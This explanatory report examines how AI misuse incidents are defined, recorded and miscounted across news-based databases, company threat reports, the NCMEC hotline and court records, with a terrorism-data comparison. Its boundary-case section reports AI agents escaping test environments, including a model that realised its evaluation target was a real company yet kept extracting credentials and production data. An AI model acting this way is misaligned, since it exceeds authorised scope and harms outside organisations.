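# Building a reliable evidence base on real-world AI misuse incidents

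## What is an AI misuse incident, and why is counting them hard?

An AI misuse incident is an event in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause or attempt harm. Examples include a fraudster cloning the voice of a victim's relative to get a bank transfer, or a gang using a chatbot to build phishing sites. Since ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI to a mass audience in 2022, researchers, nonprofits and intergovernmental bodies have collected such cases in public databases, and AI companies have published accounts of the abuse they find on their services.

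These databases hold only the events that somebody noticed, made public and wrote down, and each sorts them by its own definition, so they can't be read as crime statistics.

### Misuse and its neighbours

The definition requires a person, an intention, and a harm or attempted harm. Many bad events involving AI lack at least one of these.

In a malfunction, a system does something contrary to its task and nobody intends harm. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT attributed his worsening dizziness and pain to minor causes and discouraged him from seeking treatment, before he was hospitalised with a massive pulmonary embolism. In careless use, a person fails to check the system's output. Two lawyers for the MyPillow founder Mike Lindell filed an AI-drafted brief with nearly 30 defective or fabricated citations, and the judge fined them $3,000 each. Misbehaviour is a harmful act that an AI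 agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools) takes without anyone telling it to. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* index lists all of these alongside outright misuse, such as Google's allegation that a group called Outsider Enterprise used its Gemini model to create phishing sites. That is reasonable for an archive of everything that goes wrong with AI, but anyone who wants to count misuse has to separate out those cases, and the categories overlap. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) offer misuse, failure and security as three ways to view a case and tell editors not to treat them as mutually exclusive. For example, an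 attacker who persuades a support chatbot to hand over someone else's account has both exploited a security flaw and committed misuse.

### A boundary case

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) concerns Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic and an outside partner, Irregular, were running a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to retrieve hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the model access to the internet. The fictional target also shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, the model found the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production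 data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it went on to conclude that the real company must be part of the exercise.

This case does not meet the definition of misuse, because the people who deliberately set an AI system to attack a computer thought the target wasn't real and intended no harm to the actual company. It is harder to say what kind of incident it was. The open connection suggests carelessness, and Anthropic concedes that validating the internet access paths beforehand would have helped to surface the problem. The company calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". But it has an obvious interest in the milder label, and continuing a run after identifying a real target looks much like misbehaviour by the model. The defensible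 coding is "not misuse", with the misconfiguration and the model's conduct recorded as separate contributing causes. If the operators had known that the target was real and let the runs continue to get at its data, the same log of commands would be evidence of misuse.

The database's fields do not settle the matter. The entry names Anthropic as developer and lists both Irregular and Anthropic as deployers. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, editors also list attackers and campaign operators as deployers. A researcher who read that field as a list of offenders would wrongly count Irregular, an evaluation company, as a hacking group.

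Evidence about intent is often missing. In an older coding of 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, annotators classified 72 as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as "deliberate or expected". Reporting forms can also obscure intent. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a 29-item form for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. One mandatory item covers how the AI system relates to the incident, and it lists "overreliance and intentional misuse" as a single answer. Someone filing a report would tick the same box for the lawyers who trusted a chatbot too much and the gang that used one to build phishing sites, and only the free text could distinguish the two cases.

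### One foiled plot under three definitions

A near miss is an attempt or hazard that failed or was stopped before it caused harm. A foiled plot is a near miss, and it is also a misuse incident because misuse includes attempts. The main databases treat such plots differently.

The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. Atherton and McGregor add two conditions. The first, which they call the but-for test, is that the harm probably would not have happened in substantially the same way without the AI. The second is that, for a near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the outcome. A built-in safeguard that worked as designed does not usually qualify.

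The OECD draws its line at actual harm. For Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is a hazard, and near misses go there. (Their notion of misuse is also wider than the one used here, since it includes the unintentional kind.)

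A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), defines an incident as a sudden crisis, emergency, loss or disruption that has come to public notice and has caused or could cause harm (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). AIAAIC also invites reports of controversies through its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*.

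Incident 1688 in the AI Incident Database concerns a teenager in Quilmes, Argentina, who reportedly consulted ChatGPT while planning to shoot classmates. We can imagine two possible endings to a similar plot.

| Definition | A classmate's tip brings the police | The chatbot refuses and the planner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident, as near harm, if the AI's role passes the but-for test | Usually no incident |
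| OECD | Hazard | Hazard at most |
| AIAAIC | Incident, if the plot becomes public and amounts to a disruption or crisis | Incident only on the same terms, and publicity is unlikely |

Small details can change how the plot is classified. If the planner could have drawn up the same plan with a search engine, the plot may fall outside the AI Incident Database. If news of the plot causes pupils psychological harm, it may count as an incident rather than a hazard under the OECD's definitions, because Perset and Aranda include such harm under health. Headline totals don't show these distinctions. In early 2026, the OECD's monitor showed about 13,664 "incidents & hazards", a figure that combines harms with events that might have led to harm.

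*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that there was no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025, and itself counted near misses as incidents. Laws that require companies to report incidents add more definitions, most of them narrower. Researchers can work around the disagreement by recording in separate columns whether someone deliberately attempted harm and whether harm followed, so that others can count either one.

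### From event to data

Even with a perfect definition, most of the work of counting incidents would remain. Before an event becomes a row in a dataset, someone has to detect it, someone has to disclose it, someone has to record it in a database, and a coder has to classify it.

Detection failed repeatedly in the Claude cases. The two victim organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across the set in August while assembling material for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Even a well-resourced firm searching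 its own logs missed an incident at first, and a person who loses money to a cloned voice has no logs to search.

At the disclosure stage, offenders have good reason to stay quiet, and victims may feel ashamed or may not know that AI was involved. Recording then depends on each database's rules. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to presume against aggregate claims that can't be broken down into identifiable events, so a company's statement that it closed thousands of fraudulent accounts would normally add no incidents to the database. The OECD's monitor has drawn on reputable news outlets, so it could not include cases that no such outlet covered.

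Incidents can be misclassified even when every other step has gone right. One machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor, dated 1 December 2026, combines a test in the United Kingdom, in which OpenAI models breached a simulated network, with real data breaches and disrupted government services in Canada.

Each stage has some probability of success, given that the event got through the stage before. Their product is the capture probability, the chance that an event of a given kind ends up in a given record:

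capture probability = P(detected) × P(disclosed, if detected) × P(recorded, if disclosed) × P(correctly classified, if recorded)

The numbers below are invented.

| | AI-written scams | AI-assisted attack plots |
|---|---|---|
| Events in a year | 10,000 | 20 |
| Detected | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Disclosed, if detected | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Recorded, if disclosed | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Correctly classified, if recorded | 0.80 | 0.90 |
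| Capture probability | 0.004 | 0.62 |
| Expected rows in the database | 40 | 12 |

In this hypothetical world, scams outnumber plots 500 to one, but in its database the ratio is only about three to one. If banks get better at spotting AI-written text and the detection rate for scams doubles to 0.20, the database will show 80 scams the following year, even though crime has not changed. Perfect coding would raise the original count of 40 scams only to 50, whereas perfect detection would raise it to 400. The formula accounts only for omissions. Wrong entries add further error, as when a coder files Incident 1627 under misuse.

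### Bias, denominators and measurement

The gap between 500 to one and three to one is due to selection bias, which arises when some events are more likely than others to be recorded. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) judge that news-based databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and favour acute, dramatic events reported in English over chronic and diffuse ones. Trends would still be fairly reliable if this bias stayed constant, but it does not always do so. For example, one company's disclosure prompted another company to search, which uncovered a cluster of new cases.

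Description bias is distortion in how a database describes the events it includes. Incident 1627 is dated 30 July 2026 because Anthropic announced it then. The company did not say when the intrusion took place, only that the earliest of the three incidents went back to April. The editors explain their choice in a note, but the date field still puts all three intrusions on a single day, so a monthly chart built from it will count them all in July. The January case appears under September. Some events have no clear date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes disinformation campaigns that continue across platforms and countries and include many separate harms, so it is also unclear what to count as one incident.

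Turning a count of incidents into a rate also requires a denominator, a total to divide the count by. Paeth and colleagues counted just over 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2024, and by late 2026 its numbering had passed 1,800. That growth could come from more reporting, more use of AI, or more harm per use, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count cannot separate them. In aviation, deaths can be measured per passenger mile, and the AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall since 1970 on that measure, but AI misuse has no equivalent denominator. The OECD has noted that AI incidents get more media attention than before but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share measures coverage and could fall while harm rose.

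Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurement gives the same answer, while validity is the extent to which that answer captures what the researcher meant to measure. Two annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, independently classify every incident under one taxonomy of harms, described on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. Peer review and random checks follow, but the page still warns readers to expect mistakes. Double coding tests reliability, but it would not catch the error if both annotators read "Claude Opus 4.7 Reportedly Compromised Real Company's Production Infrastructure" and wrongly coded it as misuse.

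### What the data are for

How much these counting problems matter depends on the decision being made. A developer choosing safeguards needs to know what the user asked for, what the system did, and which control failed or worked. One well-documented case can be enough for that, and national totals hardly matter. Blocked attempts are especially valuable to the developer, but the AI Incident Database's near-harm rule tends to exclude them.

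Police need to know how many incidents are happening now, where, and which cases are linked. An allegation is often enough to start an inquiry, but a record that appears eight months after the event, as happened with the January intrusion, does little to help police prevent another.

Courts need proof about a single case, and a database entry does not supply it. Atherton and McGregor stress that "implicated" does not mean that a developer broke the law or that anyone has proven a defect. Legislators need to know whether a harm is common or serious enough to justify a rule. That requires data on prevalence and severity, and some estimate of uplift, the difference AI made to an offender's success, speed or scale.

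Forecasters can tolerate a fair number of wrong rows if the errors stay steady from year to year, but they need a stable definition and a denominator. Insurers need those too, plus the size of each loss. When Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI risk in government institutes, industry, civil society and universities, the interviewees consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe, which is a question about rates.

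## Which records of AI misuse exist, and what does each one miss?

Records of AI misuse come from people and software reading the news, AI companies monitoring their own products, hotlines and police forces, and courts. Nobody counts these incidents the way a statistical office counts burglaries, and a kind of harm that is common in one record can be almost absent from another.

### Databases built from the news

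The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor all collect incidents from published news, as *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) notes. They differ mostly in who reads the news to find incidents.

The AI Incident Database is run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a case and editors decide whether it fits the rules, but a few people handle most of this work. The database's *About* page names two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents. Anonymous submitters come next, with 156. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents, according to an MIT tracker cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Intake has been rising. The *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 covered 101 new incident IDs (Atherton,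 2025), and the one for May to July 2026 covered 148 (Atherton, 2026).

When one person does so much of the reading, his choices affect the totals. Judging by their titles, 15 of those 148 entries concern Kosovo, and 14 of the 15 make up more than half of the batch's entries on political and civic influence operations. Atherton explains that reports of AI-made media around the country's election led him to look more closely at local outlets and then search through older stories. The roundup warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Local journalists had already published many of these stories, but few were likely to enter the database until an editor looked for them. Other small countries probably have similar backlogs of unrecorded incidents.

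Totals for past years also keep changing. About 40 of the 148 entries are dated 2025, so anyone who counted that year's incidents in January 2026 missed them.

With that caveat, the 2025 entries mostly involve impersonation. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews reviewed the database's 346 cases for the year and found that 179 involved fake audio, video or images. Fraud accounted for 132 cases, 107 of which relied on deepfakes, and another 37 cases concerned violent or unsafe content. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the same database, attributes 57% of the 2025 incidents to malicious actors, compared with 35% across all years. It places 329 of 426 malicious cases under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and very few are cyberattacks.

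AI harm may be turning into AI crime, but the database could also give that impression because a cloned-voice scam makes an easy local news story, with a named victim and a sum of money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two effects on the database's counts. When the public pays more attention to AI, people report more incidents, so the count rises along with AI use whether or not harm does. As AI becomes routine, each incident attracts less coverage and more of them go unrecorded. The proposal suggests that this underreporting is probably much the larger effect.

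AIAAIC, which calls itself an independent, public-interest initiative, collects incidents more broadly than the AI Incident Database. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the two collections, removed duplicates, and found 2,872 distinct incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The AI Incident Database had issued more than 1,600 incident numbers by then, so AIAAIC seems to add roughly a thousand cases of its own.

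The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that uses software instead of an editor. Event Registry, a news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those on the same subject into events. One language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each event's articles individually, and if most of them get a different label, the event takes that label. Another model writes the summary and fills in the country, the type of harm and other fields. The page gives the daily yield as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

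The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards by November 2026, up from 13,664 early in the year. Most of these are not misuse. Three of the ten entries dated 10 November describe misuse: fake influencers selling non-existent goods in Serbia, fraudsters imitating people's writing style on WhatsApp in Turkey, and a British man who forged a takeover bid. The other seven include job cuts at Qantas, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components, and a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 6,129 incidents on the monitor after merging duplicates and keeping only entries where an AI system had contributed to actual harm. Their total across all three collections was 9,001, which is probably the best current count of recorded AI harm of every kind. Nobody has published a comparable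 total for misuse alone.

The monitor can also miscount or misdate cases that develop slowly. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The arrest, trial and sentence in a single case could therefore count as three incidents. The entry on the forged takeover bid appeared when the man's conviction and sentence made the news, so it carries the date of the news coverage rather than the date of the crime.

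Reading more news does not fix these problems. *RiskNet* (2026) covers millions of source records and hundreds of thousands of matched reports, but they still come from the media and existing repositories. Mengesha and colleagues add that governments suppress some terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons, and that harm tends to go unrecorded when the victims can't afford to sue and no reporter takes an interest. Companies could fill some of the gaps but rarely do. The AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and deployers, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found very few on record. Of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to companies with US securities filings, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%.

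### Threat reports by AI companies

In a threat report, an AI or security company describes malicious activity that it found. An AI company draws on its own logs, which can show what an offender asked for and how the model responded, information that no news database has.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, a case begins when detection tools, the company's enforcement team, outside intelligence partners or public sources point to suspicious activity. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. The company bans the accounts and adjusts its safeguards, but makes public only some of what it learns.

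Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company deliberately selected these cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that its team has found. They show what a capable offender can do with a model, but not how many offenders there are or what most of them do.

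The report's coverage differs sharply from the AI Incident Database's. It sorts its cases under seven kinds of harm: hacking, fraud, surveillance, covert influence campaigns, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. It begins with espionage and data theft by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, and political activists. The report includes distillation, whose most obvious victim is the company itself, but has no category for synthetic sexual imagery, which has a group of 12 entries in the AI Incident Database's summer batch.

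News reports and AI companies' records can differ without either being wrong, because reporters and AI companies learn about different things. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice may well tell a reporter, but a company that loses customer data has reasons to keep quiet and usually can't tell which tools the thief used. The AI company can see the thief's instructions in detail, but often can't see whom a scammer later phones. Its records also depend on its product, since a model that writes code will attract different offenders from one that makes video.

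A company also sees only the use of its own models. If an offender plans a fraud with Claude, makes the fake video with a second product and translates the script with a third, each developer sees only part of the fraud. Even within one company's records, the user account may not identify the offender. Anthropic describes attackers who stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks against other organisations, so their activity ran under that customer's credentials.

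Differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that firms that invest more in detection find more violations, so a long threat report may reflect a good security team rather than a dangerous product. An absence of cases is also ambiguous. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. Perhaps the extra safeguards on Mythos worked, or perhaps anyone who got past them also evaded detection. The cases a company caught can't show which explanation is right, and outsiders can seldom examine the logs.

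Anyone adding threat reports to a database also has to decide what one row stands for. One of Anthropic's case studies uses a single label for several clusters of activity by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. The intruders breached one software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The case study could be entered as one row for the collective, one for each cluster, one for each intrusion, or hundreds for the victims.

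### The hotline whose numbers exploded

Police statistics are based on complaints rather than news reports, but they can miss the use of AI because police usually file a crime under its legal category. A cloned-voice scam is filed as fraud, and whether anyone notes the cloning depends on the form and the officer. Hotlines that ask about AI directly should capture this better, and the largest is in the United States.

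The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Federal law requires American companies to report it when they learn of it on their services. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the line received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Companies sent all but about 170,000 of them, and five companies sent more than three quarters. About 5,700 came directly from victims.

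In 2023, NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* page gives 4,700 reports for that year and 67,000 for 2024. The count for the first half of 2025 was 485,000, which the New York Times reported in July under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives more than 1.5 million for all of 2025, about 22 times the 2024 figure.

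Most of the increase came from Amazon, which was checking images and videos from the public web before training its models on them. Its software compared each file with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse material, and Amazon reported the apparent matches to NCMEC. It filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half of the year and about 1.1 million of the year's 1.5 million.

Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains how a scan of this kind was mistaken for a wave of synthetic images. The CyberTipline form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox. NCMEC's technical documentation said that a tick meant the file was believed to be AI-generated. In practice, companies also ticked it for known material in training data, for text prompts that asked for abuse images, and for users who tried to upload such images to a chatbot. Amazon's reports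 included neither the file nor its hash, so readers could not tell these cases apart.

The explanation came out in January 2026, in a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) likewise attributed the "vast majority" of the year's AI-related reports to Amazon. By then the misreading had circulated for six months, and a Senate bill's press release had cited the newspaper article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

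Most of the reports were also false positives. Amazon had set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything, and NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the resulting false positives only a week earlier. In an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that human review had confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reported items as abuse material. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports. Its transparency report for 2025 contains the same numbers. More than a million reports that looked like AI misuse therefore did not involve AI-generated images, and most did not involve abuse at all.

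Some of the remaining reports describe serious crimes. NCMEC's AI page now excludes Amazon's scan from the 2025 total and breaks down the rest as follows.

| AI-linked reports to NCMEC in 2025, without Amazon's scan | Number |
|---|---|
| AI's role unclear | more than 200,000 |
| Users applying AI tools to existing abuse files, with no text prompt included | more than 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
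| Abuse material that companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | more than 3,000 |

The new total of just over 400,000 is about six times the figure for 2024, but the two may not be comparable. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn. If those carried the same tick, nearly half of the 2024 total had a similar origin, and a like-for-like comparison would show about an elevenfold rise. It is unclear from the reports how much of that rise came from more abuse and how much from more diligent reporting, and half of them don't establish what the AI did. A NCMEC executive told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from everyone other than Amazon had come in "really, really small volumes", which is hard to reconcile with a total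 of 400,000.

The same form has also produced an undercount. Between January 2023 and December 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated. NCMEC staff, who label files themselves, put more than 158,000 in that category. The staff labels are much better evidence than the checkbox of how much synthetic abuse material reaches the hotline, though they cover only files that a company or a member of the public sent in.

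Old figures can stay in circulation after they are corrected. NCMEC's AI page leads with the 400,000 figure, but its annual report still gives 1.5 million and explains Amazon's share in the next sentence. Reports of child sex trafficking are a clearer example of a count that changed because of a rule. According to *The Work Never Stops*, companies filed 8,480 of these reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a new law required them to report the crime. NCMEC plausibly interprets the rise as a more realistic picture of a crime that already existed.

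### Court records

Courts can establish facts that the other sources mostly infer, such as who the offender was, what they intended and whether the AI-made material existed. In the British takeover case, for example, the OECD entry says Christopher Woolcott used ChatGPT to forge documents and create fake identities for a £154 million bid for Touchstone Exploration, aiming to move its share price. He received a suspended prison sentence. The AI Incident Database's summer batch includes American prosecutions under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, and an Egyptian conviction for blackmail with fabricated sexual content.

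These cases reached the databases largely because journalists wrote about them. The OECD lists adding court rulings among its next steps, but none of the three collections is based on a systematic search of court files, so no total is available. A prosecution also requires an offender whom police can identify and reach, which rules out many scammers abroad. It can come years after the crime, and an indictment is only an allegation.

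Searching judgments for the names of chatbots would distort the sample in a different way, by over-representing careless lawyers. Judges see false citations and other AI errors directly because lawyers submit them to the court. The summer batch has 19 entries on such errors in formal records, many of them from court filings.

### Datasets on a single harm

Researchers who build narrower collections can ask better questions about each case, but they often start from the same material. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from the three news-based collections, so it also relies on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. The paper notes that every account comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child. It also warns that one product can generate many incidents, so the number of cases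 is not the number of separate failures.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of incidents involving AI agents, including both misuse and malfunction. It states that its counts "track who publishes". One independent research site supplies more of the records than any other source, and vendors with established disclosure programmes are more visible than those without.

The Kosovo entries show how much a count of political deepfakes depends on where somebody looked. Violent attackers' use of chatbots is rarer and harder to find. The AI Incident Database's summer batch includes a mass shooting at Florida State University, a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, and an attempted stabbing at a police station in Tira, Israel. In each case, the attacker allegedly or reportedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand. All three incidents happened in spring 2025 and entered the database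 about a year later. Such cases probably come to light because police examine a suspect's devices after an attack. That process would miss someone who asked the same questions but never attacked anyone, so the entries can't show what share of people who ask go on to attack.

### What falls outside every record

Some misuse appears in none of these sources, and the largest gap is probably misuse of openly downloadable models. When someone runs one on a private computer, no company logs the use, bans an account or writes a threat report. The output may surface later on a social network or in a victim's inbox, usually with nothing to show which model made it. Most of the AI Incident Database's cases for 2025 named no tool, so even recorded cases can't be divided reliably between hosted and private models. Comparing companies' reports would make it seem that all misuse involves hosted models.

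Many victims never learn that AI played a part. A well-written phishing message looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and victims who report it at all report it as fraud. People also now suspect AI in anything strange, sometimes wrongly, so the AI Incident Database has good reason to use "purportedly" in many of its titles. In one entry, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly labelled an authentic video of Benjamin Netanyahu a deepfake.

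Language coverage is more uneven. The OECD's monitor picks up stories from Serbia, Turkey, Bulgaria and South Korea, while the hand-edited collections rely heavily on English-language sources. No one knows how many incidents are missed as a result, partly because researchers seldom record the country where an incident happened; neither the child-safety dataset nor the agent registry includes it.

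Records of failed attempts are the scarcest. According to the agent registry, people seldom report cases where controls worked. NCMEC's count of 30,000 attempts to generate abuse material is a rare published figure, and it exists because the law requires companies to report. Companies know how often their models refuse requests for help with fraud, hacking or attack planning, and they could publish those numbers. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a rise in successful misuse comes from more people trying or a larger share succeeding.

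| Source | How a case gets in | Latest size | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors and the public submit published reports | Numbering up to 1,618 at the end of July 2026, per Atherton | Places and topics nobody has searched; cyberattacks; blocked attempts |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions and news | 2,872 incidents together with the AI Incident Database, after merging | Harms without publicity; misuse mixed with wider controversies |
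| OECD monitor | Language models sort a daily news feed | About 18,935 incidents and hazards | Unreported events; misuse buried among job cuts and policy news; slow cases |
| Company threat reports | Investigators select notable cases from their own service | No totals | Routine misuse; other firms' models; private models; undetected offenders |
| NCMEC | Companies and the public file reports | 21.3 million in 2025, just over 400,000 of them AI-linked without Amazon's scan | AI's role in half of the AI-linked reports; material that nobody detects or reports |
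| Police statistics | Victims complain and officers classify the offence | No general AI total | The tool behind the crime; victims who don't come forward |
| Court records | Prosecutors bring a case | No central collection | Unidentified or foreign offenders; recent crimes |
| Single-harm datasets | Researchers filter existing collections or public disclosures | 1,331 child-related incidents; 487 agent records | Whatever their sources left out |

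## What do terrorism databases show about the events that go unrecorded?

Studying the AI databases alone can't show which incidents they miss, because they contain only the recorded ones. Terrorism researchers have the same problem but more experience with it. Analysts have counted attacks from news reports since the 1970s, and in a few places researchers have checked those counts against other records.

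### How a news report becomes a recorded attack

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD), housed at START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. *Introducing the Global Terrorism Database* (LaFree and Dugan, 2007) explains why terrorism researchers depend on the press. Criminologists usually count crimes from police records or from surveys of victims or offenders, but all three work badly for terrorism. Prosecutors often charge suspected terrorists with ordinary offences, attacks are too rare to show up in victim surveys, and few active terrorists agree to interviews.

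To be included in the GTD, an attack must be intentional, involve violence or the threat of it, and be carried out by someone other than a state. It must also meet at least two of the three conditions in START's *Frequently Asked Questions*: it had a political, economic, religious or social goal; it was intended to coerce or intimidate people beyond the immediate victims; and it took place outside legitimate warfare.

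START's *The Benefits and Drawbacks of Methodological Advancements in Data Collection and Coding* describes how the team found attacks after it rebuilt its methods in 2012. Software downloaded about 1.3 million articles a day, and a keyword search cut these to about 7,000. A program then removed articles with nearly identical wording, which left about 2,500. A machine-learning model scored those for relevance, and people read the 550 or so that scored well. An attack could therefore go unrecorded if no outlet reported it, the report lacked the right keywords, or the model gave the report a low score. The OECD's AI monitor works in much the same way, except that models also do the final reading.

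According to Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*, attacks that failed, killed fewer people or happened in remote places are the most likely to be missing. Finding out how many are missing requires a second list of attacks that doesn't come from the news.

### Three databases against the police files

For *Peering through the Kaleidoscope* (2016), Behlendorf, Belur and Kumar obtained such a list from the police of Andhra Pradesh, an Indian state where Maoist insurgents known as Naxalites were fighting the government. Local stations reported every Naxalite-related event, and the state's intelligence bureau compiled the reports. They compared the police records for 2005 to 2009 with three databases: the GTD; the Worldwide Incidents Tracking System (WITS), which the US National Counterterrorism Center built from national and international news; and the South Asia Terrorism Portal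 (SATP), which a New Delhi institute compiles largely from local and regional sources.

The police list had 1,436 events. The researchers applied the GTD's criteria for terrorist attacks to all four sources, which removed about 630 police events and left 806. Nearly half of the removed events were extortion or looting for money, and about half were exchanges of fire in which it was unclear who had attacked first. Without this step, WITS, with 296 attacks, would have seemed to hold about a fifth of the police total, and much of the gap would have come from different definitions.

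Coders then looked for each attack in the other sources, allowing the dates to differ by up to 14 days. When details were vague, they tended to declare a match, so the study probably errs towards overstating the databases' coverage.

| | Police | WITS | SATP | GTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks matched to police records | 806 | 256 | 174 | 19 |
| Share of all police-recorded attacks | 100% | 32% | 22% | 2% |
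| Share of the 309 fatal attacks | 100% | 52% | 40% | 4% |
| Share of the 497 non-fatal attacks | 100% | 19% | 10% | 1% |
| Fatal attacks as a share of the source's matched attacks | 38% | 63% | 71% | 63% |

Together, the three databases held 293 of the attacks, or 36%, only 14% more than WITS held alone. They overlapped partly because the GTD used SATP to find cases between 2008 and 2011, and WITS also used it for part of the time it operated.

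The 513 attacks missing from all three databases were mostly non-lethal, but they mattered locally. Within two years the insurgents destroyed telephone equipment on nine occasions, and the databases recorded none of them. The databases recorded 18 of the more than 100 attacks that targeted people such as liquor sellers, election workers and building contractors.

### How missing events change the picture

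The last row of the table follows from the two above it. If F is the true number of fatal attacks, N the number of non-fatal ones, and c the capture probability for each kind, then:

fatal share in the database = (F × c_fatal) ÷ (F × c_fatal + N × c_non-fatal)

For WITS, taking the police figures as the truth, this gives:

(309 × 0.518) ÷ (309 × 0.518 + 497 × 0.193) = 160 ÷ 256 = 63%

The true share was 38%. A reader of WITS would conclude that most Naxalite attacks killed someone, when most did not.

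The size of this distortion depends on the ratio between the two capture probabilities, which is about 2.7 for WITS. The GTD captured far fewer attacks of both kinds, but its ratio is almost the same, so its fatal share is also 63%, though with only 19 attacks the match is partly luck. A database can therefore grow many times larger and still be just as misleading about how deadly the typical attack is.

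This kind of selection can also make a policy look successful when it isn't. Suppose that under police pressure the insurgents had replaced 100 killings with 100 beatings. The police total would have stayed at 806, but the expected number in WITS would have fallen from 256 to about 224. Behlendorf and colleagues warn that an apparent drop in terrorism may hide this sort of shift towards softer targets.

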